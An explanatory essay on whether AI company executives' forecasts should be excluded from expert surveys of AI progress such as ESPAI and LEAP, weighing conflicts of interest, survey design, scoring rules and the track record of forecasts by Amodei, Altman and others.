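# Whether forecasts by AI industry executives should be excluded from expert surveys of AI progress

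## Who is asked in surveys of AI progress, and are company executives among them?

Surveys of experts are a common way to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance. Researchers question people who build the technology, study it or work on policy for it, and combine the answers into a published figure, such as the year by which half the group expects some milestone. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that their survey put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by midcentury at roughly 50 percent, and that later surveys have tended to give earlier dates.

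The heads of AI companies also make forecasts, mostly in interviews and essays, and tend to predict faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that prominent company leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the experts on its panel reject such short timelines. The leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not. They also gain or lose money and influence depending on what they predict, a conflict of interest that could sway their forecasts or how they state them. Some people conclude that expert surveys should exclude executives. Others reply that a few executives among hundreds of respondents can do little harm and may know something useful.

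Judging by the surveys' recruitment methods, executives mostly do not appear to be among the respondents, though both sides of the debate over excluding them tend to assume they are.

### Surveys, panels and aggregates

An expert survey is a questionnaire for people whom the organizers have picked for their knowledge of a subject. Respondents usually answer once, without discussing the questions with each other. In a forecasting panel the same people return again and again with new forecasts, and the organizers word the questions so that someone can later grade the answers. Repetition has a further use, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out: it may help to separate people who changed their minds for a reason from people whose answers merely wobble. (There is also the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and revise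 their own over several rounds. The same review mentions a count of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024.)

A scored forecast is one that someone can grade against the outcome, and most public statements about AI do not qualify. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that something one could reasonably call artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive in five to ten years, possibly nearer five. AGI means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ, and Hassabis attached no probability to his range. Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, asked their panel to forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model will have reached by a stated date on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Panelists give a middle estimate, plus the two values that they think the result has a 25 percent and a 75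 percent chance of falling below.

To find respondents, researchers decide whose opinion they want, list those people in a sampling frame, and invite all of them or a random sample. The list may leave out people who belong on it, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Either problem produces a selection effect, a bias caused by who is in a group rather than by what its members do after joining. The AI industry also has a selection effect, since people who expect AI to advance fast are more likely to found or join AI companies.

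The aggregate is the single figure that represents the whole group. Suppose five people forecast 10, 12, 15, 20 and 90 percent for some event. The median, or middle answer, is 15 percent. The mean, or average, is 29.4 percent because the one high answer raises it. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most questions. They use means where respondents spread 100 percent over several scenarios, since the medians of such answers may not add up to 100. They also note that the usual case for aggregates assumes the judgments are independent and unbiased. A conflict of interest could bias a respondent's judgment.

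### Authors of research papers

The longest-running series of large surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at leading AI conferences, and most surveys of AI experts before 2025 also drew on conference proceedings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 edition, and a newer edition came out in September 2026.

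ESPAI selects people by authorship of conference papers, regardless of employer or rank, so a researcher at OpenAI qualifies in the same way as a professor. A chief executive who is still an author on conference papers could be invited, but one who came up through finance or product management could not, however much they know about the company's next model. ESPAI therefore includes industry respondents (participants who work for companies that build or sell AI), but it neither targets executives nor excludes them.

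The survey differs from a scored panel in two other ways. Its organizers have paid people for taking part rather than for accuracy. Each edition is also mainly a new sample, although some people have answered more than one, which let researchers match their earlier and later replies. The views of those who reply may also be skewed. In the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, respondents had spent less time in the field and had lower citation scores than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with more optimistic views on when human-level machine intelligence would come.

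### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Members receive five or six questions roughly once a month. Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Across the first three rounds, 339 experts from four communities completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

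The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions as the experts. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The institute reports these groups' forecasts separately, so they aren't included in the expert aggregate.

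The recruiters found people for the industry group in two main ways. They identified core contributors to the latest models from about 20 leading AI developers, ranked by the computing power behind their models and the models' positions on a public leaderboard. They also randomly selected engineering and research staff from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. Both methods select people for their technical work, so a founder who still does research could be included as a core contributor, but not for running the company.

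Of the 76 industry members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. These 20 are about 6 percent of all the experts. Another 21 work for other leading developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The researchers found the remaining 35 in other ways, such as through lists of highly cited computer scientists or a colleague's recommendation, and classified them as industry because of where they now work.

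Industry people were also the hardest to recruit. The table gives Murphy and colleagues' figures by the group in which they first listed each person, before that sorting. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Group | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
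| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Confidentiality may be part of the reason. Several panel members decline particular questions because they hold inside information. The case for including executives rests largely on what they know, but the panel doesn't benefit from that knowledge if someone with access to an unreleased model has to skip the questions where that access would help.

Not everyone who joined answers every round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in the second round, 57 of them from industry.

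#### Weights, scores and payment

Some kinds of people are more likely to reply than others, so Murphy and colleagues adjust the results by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst gives each respondent a weight, adjusts the weights to match a target on one characteristic, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample roughly matches all the targets. LEAP's targets include age, experience, education and employment at a top AI developer. Each of the four expert communities gets a quarter of the total weight, regardless of its size.

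The survey's organizers give company staff more weight because too few of those they invited replied. People at the top developers were 18 percent of the original invitees but only 8 percent of those who answered the first round. Weighting raises their share to 16 percent, so each of them counts about twice on average. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, were 14 percent of invitees but 28 percent of respondents, and weighting reduces their share to 12 percent. Murphy and colleagues found that these adjustments did not change their headline results.

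Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. On top of this the institute awards prizes for accuracy, using what statisticians call proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by stating what he or she really believes. The Brier score shows how that works. If a forecaster states probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't, and lower is better. For someone whose real belief is *q*, the expected score is

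*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who shades the answer up or down should therefore expect a penalty, but that penalty may be too small to influence someone whose company's valuation is at stake.

Some LEAP questions can't be settled by an outside fact, so the organizers use the panel's own later answers. For one of these questions, experts forecast which scenario (slow, moderate or rapid progress) panelists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress. On questions like this, panelists make the forecast and, if they stay on the panel, also help decide the correct answer.

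#### The TIME 100 invitations

One of LEAP's recruitment sources includes executives. Murphy and colleagues invited the honorees of TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, 173 people in all. The 2023 list includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as well as Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Robin Li of Baidu. The 2024 list includes Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the self-driving car company Waymo, along with a comedian and the chair of a US regulator. The recruiters dropped honorees who fitted none of the four expert communities, but the head of a well-funded AI company would seem to fit the industry one. The best-documented panel in the field therefore has no rule against executives, and its recruiters apparently invited some of the most famous ones.

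Twelve honorees joined the panel, spread across its expert groups. The working paper doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether any is a sitting executive. There may be none, since the lists include many academics, policy people and company researchers. The institute also regularly contrasts its panel with the heads of AI companies, which weakly suggests that it doesn't think of those heads as members.

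### The survey of economic effects

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors, among them Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, published a working paper on how AI will affect growth, productivity and employment. Its sample is smaller and leans toward economists. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter that summarizes the study, lists 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 who work on AI policy among the participants. The researchers also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely each of three scenarios for AI up to 2030 was and forecast how each would affect the economy.

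According to the newsletter, the researchers combined the industry and policy specialists as "AI experts" when comparing groups. The newsletter's author notes that this group expected a larger boost to growth than the others did, and attributes part of the difference to people "talking your own book", the financial phrase for praising what one already owns. That may be true of some of them, but 25 of the 52 people in the group work on policy, and most of those presumably have no such holdings to promote. Testing whether company staff slant their answers would require separate results for the industry respondents.

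### Three things that "including executives" can mean

People who argue about executives in surveys often have different situations in mind. An executive may sit on a panel whose forecasts are scored and answer the same questions as everyone else. A writer may treat an executive's public statement as a data point. Or a survey may include employees of AI companies, and critics may describe it as reflecting the industry's views.

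Executives' forecasts are most visible in public quotations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on LEAP's fourth round, quotes Altman, who was not on the panel, as saying that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would come "pretty soon". The panel was asked in what year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by the end of 2032. The two forecasts differ in headcount, valuation and number of companies, so they don't show how far apart Altman and the median expert are.

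Another Forecasting Research Institute post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), has the same weakness. It cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as giving a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It places this next to the LEAP experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The forecasts surely differ a lot, but the size of the gap is unclear because extinction and catastrophe are different events and Amodei's forecast has no exact end date.

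Some reviewers go further and grade the quotations. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores AI company leaders, superforecasters, AI researchers and himself against 18 months of events. Such a comparison treats executives as one expert group among several, even though nobody gave them a questionnaire and they may never have agreed to be scored. The grader has to decide afterwards which remarks to count and what would have made them true, whereas a panel's organizers settle both before anyone answers.

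ESPAI, LEAP and the economic-effects survey all include people who work in the AI industry, and the organizers of LEAP and the economic-effects survey sought them out. Few of these people are likely to be executives. An engineer at a large developer may own stock in the company and may share colleagues' feelings about the next model, but doesn't give interviews to raise capital. A survey answer that is reported only as part of a median is also a poor way to promote a company.

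The dispute over exclusion is mostly about who takes part in the surveys. An executive's forecast enters the aggregate only if the executive is a respondent, and organizers can control who they survey but not whom others quote. The newsletter on the economic survey concludes that experts largely agree on a moderate impact if one ignores "the AI boosters à la Sam Altman", but it reports no survey answer from Altman that could be removed. Organizers could exclude all company staff, but that would be a much bigger step than excluding executives. On LEAP, it would remove 76 of 339 experts, including most of those with direct experience of building the leading models.

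Evidence is thinnest on whether executives should have seats on expert panels. There is no known set of scored forecasts by sitting executives, so people on both sides argue from what executives say in public or from how their employees answer surveys. Neither is a close substitute, because executives speaking in public have investors and customers listening, unlike panelists, and employees usually have less inside knowledge and less at stake than the person who runs the company.

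## Why might a conflict of interest disqualify an executive's forecast?

In 2025 Todd published an essay arguing that AGI by 2030 was a realistic possibility, and he opened it with the shrinking timelines of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Several readers on an effective altruism forum objected to the opening. One wrote that company heads have overwhelming motives to give the shortest timeline they can, because they compete for investment and promoting the company is part of their job. This reader argued that nobody listens much to crypto executives on the future of crypto, tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco, or Elon Musk on the future of Tesla and SpaceX. Another added that Musk had predicted nearly every year since 2015 that full self-driving was about a year away.

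Todd had written in the essay that the executives were probably too optimistic. But he replied that the forecasts concerned capability, not harm, and that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. He would neither defer to the industry nor ignore it. The critic answered that carmakers have reason to exaggerate too, since governments may subsidize a technology they expect to improve.

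The critic wanted readers to treat executives' statements as weak evidence, which is milder than excluding them, and was willing to hear from workers and technicians inside the companies, especially off the record. The case for excluding executives from a survey also depends on the premise that organizers can't remove or correct for the bias, so an executive's answer makes the aggregate worse.

### Tobacco, crypto, Tesla and cars

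The tobacco comparison is the weakest of the four. A tobacco executive who vouched for cigarettes was denying harm the product was already causing, and a company can keep up such a denial for decades because the harm is slow and hard to trace. A capability forecast is about what a future product will do, and customers and outside testers will see whether it was right. A closer parallel would be an AI executive's assurance that the company's models are safe, and Todd's reply gives no reason to trust such assurances.

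An AI executive's aggressive forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Investors who believe the forecast supply money, the money buys computing power, and more computing power speeds up research. This effect is limited, because belief alone can't make a model able to prove a theorem. Forecasts about crypto can be more self-fulfilling, because they are mostly forecasts of a price, which can rise merely because people believe it will.

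Todd's distinction between capability and harm doesn't address the Tesla example, because self-driving is a capability. Musk ran the company building it and presumably knew more about its progress than almost any outsider, yet by the critics' account his forecasts were wrong year after year. Inside knowledge of a capability therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though one notorious case doesn't show how common such failures are.

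The comparison with carmakers holds for some questions. A carmaker already has designs for the next few years' models, and top speed has an agreed measure. AI companies are in much the same position with a model they have trained but not released. AGI is different because it has no agreed measure and perhaps no design. Todd made a similar point later in the exchange, saying that the companies are most worth hearing on specific capabilities over the next two or three years. If so, an executive's answer to LEAP's question about FrontierMath scores deserves more attention than the same executive's date for AGI.

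### How a stake can distort a forecast

An executive might predict too early a date for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The executive may state a date that he or she doesn't believe, or a commercial stake may have shaped the belief. Optimists may also be more likely to become executives. People with nothing to sell may still shade their forecasts to look well informed.

#### Saying what one does not believe

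Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, reported that some academics regard AI companies' claims that superhuman AI is near as marketing. One of them, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". That would give executives a motive to predict early dates, but it isn't evidence that any of them privately expects a later one.

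Stock analysts are a better-documented case. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) lists several reasons why analysts are too optimistic: their employers want investment-banking business and trading commissions, and the analysts want access to the companies they cover. The same chapter cites a finding by Hong and Kubik that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than others, after controlling for accuracy.

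Marinovic and colleagues also put a reward for optimism into a mathematical model. A forecaster has some private evidence, combines it with what everyone knows, and publishes a forecast. Clients then work out from the forecast what the private evidence must have been. Normally the forecaster gains by seeming to have had evidence close to the truth. In the slanted version, the forecaster gains most by seeming to have had evidence that was more optimistic than the truth by an amount β. The published forecast then contains a constant bias of

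βθτ / [(1 − θ)(τ + ν)].

Here θ is how much the forecaster cares about reputation relative to beating rivals (the result holds only when θ is below a certain threshold), τ is the precision of the private evidence, and ν is the precision of public information. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high value means little noise. The bias grows with both β and τ. It grows with τ because a well-informed forecaster normally adjusts the forecast a lot in response to private evidence, so it takes a large shift to make that evidence seem more favorable than it is.

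If executives resemble the forecasters in this model, their inside knowledge makes them slant their forecasts more. But Marinovic and colleagues cite work by Fang and Yasuda in which personal reputation restrained real analysts who had conflicts of interest, which suggests that the best-informed analysts may slant their forecasts less.

#### Motivated belief

Even a sincere executive may give favorable evidence too much weight without noticing, having spent years and a fortune on a technology and heard mostly from colleagues who have done the same. This bias would explain Musk's self-driving forecasts as well as deliberate exaggeration would.

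The difference matters a lot for a survey, because incentives for honesty don't correct sincere errors. LEAP's scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, whatever shaped that belief. Repeated scoring might still help a little by showing an executive that their earlier forecasts predicted events too soon, but only if the questions resolve within a year or two and the executive learns from the results.

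#### Selection

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join a company that is putting a lot of resources into them. This explanation doesn't depend on financial stakes, so such an executive could give away all their shares and still forecast the same date.

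The same sorting affects people who stay outside the companies. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them presumably stayed in universities because they doubted what the companies were doing. If organizers removed executives on the grounds that optimists become executives, the doubters would remain, and the panel would lean further toward late dates. Selection is therefore a weak reason to disqualify one side, though it is a reason to balance the panel.

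#### Forecasting to impress

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied people such as economic forecasters, whose careers depend on a reputation for being well informed. In their model everyone shares a public estimate μ of some quantity, with precision ν, and each forecaster also has private evidence *s*, with precision τ. The honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

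*h* = (τ*s* + νμ) / (τ + ν).

Suppose the public estimate for some AI milestone is 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is 2035, halfway between the two. Clients who believe the forecaster is honest will infer from this that the private evidence pointed to 2030, and when the milestone arrives they will judge the forecaster's talent by how close 2030 was. But the forecaster's own best guess is 2035, so the forecaster would prefer clients to infer private evidence of 2035. A forecast of 2037.5 would lead them to do so, because it is what an honest person with that evidence would predict.

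If clients take a forecast at face value, the forecaster has a reason to move it closer to the consensus. Clients who understand this will stop taking precise forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters can then convey only coarse information, such as whether their evidence points to an earlier or later date than the consensus.

Competition has the opposite effect. In a contest that only the closest forecast wins, it pays to move away from the crowd, because fewer people share the prize for a correct guess far from the consensus. The weight on private evidence rises from τ/(τ + ν) to

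[√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν.

With the numbers above, this is about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the forecast moves from 2035 to about 2033.8. Forecasters who privately know they are good have another reason to exaggerate. Better-informed people depart further from the consensus, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of talent.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated which tendency is stronger by fitting a model with both motives to forecasts of US economic growth that *BusinessWeek* collected between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, roughly twice the 0.13 that an honest forecaster would have given it. This suggests that they exaggerated, although overconfidence alone would produce the same pattern.

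An executive who hopes to be remembered as the one who saw AGI coming is in this kind of contest. In other ways, the theory fits an academic or a superforecaster better than an executive. Ottaviani and Sørensen explicitly exclude "partisan" forecasters, whose payoff depends on the investments people make because of the forecast, and their basic model assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome. An AI executive uses a timeline to raise money and then decides how much of that money to spend on research.

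### What anonymity and scoring could remove

In principle, an anonymous survey should remove most of an executive's reason to misstate a forecast deliberately or to forecast to impress. If nobody can tell which answer came from the head of OpenAI, giving an early date won't help the company raise capital or earn its head a reputation for boldness. An executive who hopes to shift the published aggregate would still have a reason to misstate a forecast.

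Experience with economic forecasts suggests that anonymity may not make executives more candid. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies participants only by code numbers so that they feel free to say what they think. Marinovic and colleagues cite industry experts who say that forecasters often submit the forecast they have already prepared for publication. Changing it takes effort, and they may worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference. Forecasts in this survey were also more widely spread than those in a comparable survey that named its participants. We would expect the opposite if anonymity discouraged exaggeration, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis by Stark, who found that forecasters face similar incentives in anonymous and named surveys.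 An AI executive would have a stronger reason than most to repeat the public figure, since a leaked private answer that contradicted it could be used in a shareholder lawsuit.

Scoring addresses a different part of the problem, the pull toward the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this pull disappears if clients commit in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors, because the honest forecast is then the most rewarding one. LEAP's scoring rules are such a commitment, though a prize that only the top few scorers could win would undo some of the benefit by turning the panel back into a contest. For executives, however, LEAP's payments are tiny compared with their stake in their company, and nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 until long after the company has raised money and spent it.

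Anonymity and scoring do little to correct selection bias, but survey organizers can address it through recruitment and weighting. Anonymity does not reduce motivated belief, and scoring corrects it slowly if at all, so exclusion has its clearest advantage over better survey design in dealing with this distortion. But motivated belief is also the hardest of these distortions to demonstrate in a particular person, and it is not unique to executives.

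### Which way does the incentive point?

Critics usually assume that an executive's stake favors early dates, and there are many reasons it would. As Barfield notes, early predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it. They also attract researchers who want to be there when the milestone is reached, and they can raise the price at which a company or its staff sell shares.

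Executives also have reasons to be cautious in their forecasts. A legislator who hears that machines will outdo people within two years has a reason to regulate now. A company whose chief executive publicly predicted a dangerous capability may find it harder to argue in court that the damage it caused was unforeseeable. Investors can sue over misleading figures, so companies tend to be more careful with financial projections than with interview remarks about AGI.

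One participant in the 2025 exchange pointed out that the companies' revenue projections looked modest compared with their claims about AI. OpenAI reportedly didn't expect to make a profit until 2029, when it foresaw revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027. Microsoft's annual revenue was already about $250 billion. Todd replied that revenue lags behind capability, that powerful systems might at first work mainly on AI research instead of serving customers, and that OpenAI may have thought investors wouldn't believe higher figures. When asked whether OpenAI was therefore telling the truth about AGI and lying about its revenue, Todd said he didn't especially trust either statement.

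In the same exchange, the critic of executives conceded that any who spoke against their companies' interests would be worth listening to intently. Warnings of danger might seem to qualify, since they may invite regulation or put off customers. Barfield reports that company heads have sometimes coupled their forecasts with warnings that AGI could threaten humanity.

But such warnings are poor evidence that executives forecast against their interests. The danger is urgent only if powerful AI is near, so a warning reinforces an early forecast. Warnings may also benefit companies commercially. Kersting complained to Barfield that companies make everyone else dependent on them by calling their technology so dangerous that only they can operate it.

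Executives' forecasts would not need to be excluded if their bias were constant and well understood. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that rational readers can reverse a consistent distortion and recover the evidence behind the forecast. But the direction of AI executives' bias seems to depend on the audience and the question, and its size is unknown. This unpredictability is a better argument for exclusion than the claim that executives always exaggerate.

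### Who else has a stake?

Organizers who excluded everyone with a stake would have few people left to ask.

Employees who own shares have the conflict of interest most like an executive's. An engineer whose stock is worth many times his salary gains from the same events as the chief executive. Even a critic who wanted to hear from technicians accepted that they would be biased. An academic whose laboratory relies on a company's grants or computing power has a similar but smaller stake.

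People who worry about AI can also gain from short timelines. Todd told his readers that, in his experience, the belief that powerful AI might come soon is the thing most likely to make people take the risks more seriously. (He also said that his own investments were heavily exposed to short timelines.) A think tank that works to reduce those risks therefore has an interest in early dates, even if it has no stake in any company's profits, and so does a foundation that funds surveys out of the same concern. Organizers who hope for another grant choose the survey's questions, sample and headline, and those choices could matter more than any one respondent's answer. LEAP gives less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism, but weighting answers can't correct a bias in the choice of questions.

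Skeptics have reputations to protect too. Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. If he was right, his own research program, which took a different approach, would look better. He was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so a senior job at an AI company doesn't guarantee enthusiasm for the industry's main method.

In the fifth round of the LEAP panel, participants forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters had an obvious stake in this question, and one who wanted to protect their profession would presumably give a late date. Yet the median superforecaster said 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. These figures appear in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,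 a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had called superforecasters the most bullish group on this question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, disputed the word "bullish" and said many of the superforecasters thought an AI win on this test would mean little. The human baseline dates from 2024, and many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where computers have better access to the facts. The test's organizers also try out several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. These objections are reasonable, but they are also what one would expect from a company whose product is under threat. If the stake had an effect here, it influenced how people interpreted the milestone more than the dates they gave, although nobody knows what dates the superforecasters would have given without a stake.

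An executive usually has more money at stake than any of these people, but that is a difference of degree, and some early employees probably own more stock than some hired chief executives. Two other differences look more like ones of kind. Speaking well of the company is part of an executive's job, as the critics said in 2025, but not part of an engineer's or a professor's. Executives also have power over what they forecast. The head of an AI company can decide how much computing power a project gets, when to release a model, and whether to enter it for a benchmark before a survey question closes.

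An executive's duty to promote the company matters most in public. Anonymous survey answers can't promote the company, so this duty is a better reason to ignore executives' interviews than to exclude their survey answers. Executives can also influence the outcomes they forecast, even when they answer anonymously. That influence would give them an unfair advantage in the competition for LEAP's prizes, but the people who use the survey want accurate forecasts, and someone who can make a forecast come true is well placed to give one.

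## What do executives know, and how accurate have they been?

The main argument for asking executives is that they know things outsiders don't. They can use models before release, read the results of internal tests and see how much computing power the company plans to buy. Todd thinks company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. He guesses that progress will take longer than they expect, but perhaps only by a few years.

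Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026, gives examples of such information. Anthropic tracks how much of its code its model Claude writes and how often staff have to correct Claude or take over from it. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges success, so the figure deserves some caution. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research would want these numbers, but outsiders had to wait until Anthropic chose to publish them.

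Musk's self-driving predictions suggest that access to information doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Several executives have also made predictions about AI in general with specific dates, some of which have passed.

### Amodei on AI-written code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within "three to six months", or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months, by March 2026, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", a more tentative forecast (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

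Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all software, he was wrong by a wide margin. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that developers at more than 400 companies estimated that AI wrote, on average, 27.4 percent of their code in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9 percent in the second. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a program trained to recognize AI-written code and put the share at 29 percent of US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a count of changes to widely used open-source software, found that programmers had declared the use of AI in 5.32 percent of the changes made in July 2026, up from 0.48 percent the previous August. That is a minimum, because many people who use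 AI don't declare it.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the forecast a year later. Its writer, a technology blogger, had put the date in his calendar expecting to laugh at the forecast, but he thought AI may well have been generating 90 percent or more of new lines of code by then. This conflicts less with the other figures than it seems to, because AI can generate a lot of code that nobody keeps.

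Amodei's forecast was more accurate if he meant only Anthropic's code. A little over seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent, and counting all single-use scripts would bring the company's figure closer to that level. Redwood, an AI safety research group, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check its estimate.

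By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, though not uniformly. News articles repeated the first answer. Redwood found the failure to correct that answer more worrying than the forecast.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. According to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent. According to Anthropic's essay, the share was more than 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. The leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or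 more include scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote. The footnote also describes the 80 percent figure as conservative, because the company can't trace all of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were not typed by humans.

Redwood expected the forecast to come true, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, two to three times as long as the middle of his range. But Anthropic discloses that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Weeks later, Amodei predicted an enormous rise, and most of it happened. A cautious extrapolation from a few percent would probably have made a larger error in the other direction. This supports Todd's description fairly well.

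A single miss is also weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. Redwood interpreted Amodei's range as a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months, which leaves a 35 percent chance of the miss that occurred. Redwood had expected a miss, and estimated that it would have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei, which is a real but modest advantage. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it, so Redwood would have needed to give a miss a little more than 70 percent.

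### Amodei on systems better than almost all humans

In January 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In an interview at Davos that month, quoted in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than humans at almost everything over the next two or three years. In March, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said models as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields were two, three or maybe four years away. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent, and executives rarely attach a probability to their forecasts.

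Amodei made these statements within about ten weeks of each other, but their latest deadlines are the end of 2027, January 2028 and March 2029, so critics and defenders can judge him by different dates. None of these dates has passed, so the forecast is still open.

When an interviewer at Davos reminded Amodei of his earlier prediction in January 2026, he said it was hard to know exactly when something would happen, but he didn't think it would be "that far off". Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) also quotes a new prediction from him, that a model might be doing "all of what software engineers do end to end" in six to twelve months (July 2026 to January 2027). In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, reported that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. Choosing what to build is a large part of a senior engineer's job, so by Anthropic's account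 Claude was still some way from doing everything Amodei had predicted.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (3)* (2025), a post on a Czech blog). An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

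Two weeks after that deadline, *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) judged that the forecast had failed. But it described Altman as predicting that "fully autonomous" AIs would enter the workforce, and Altman's sentence does not go that far. There is some evidence for the weaker claim. Cherny said in January 2026 that he had not written any code himself for more than two months, and Anthropic's output of code per engineer began to climb in 2025. However, an AI company using its own product is hardly typical, and lines of code are a poor measure of what a company produces. Altman could also argue that he had only raised a possibility, because his sentence included "may".

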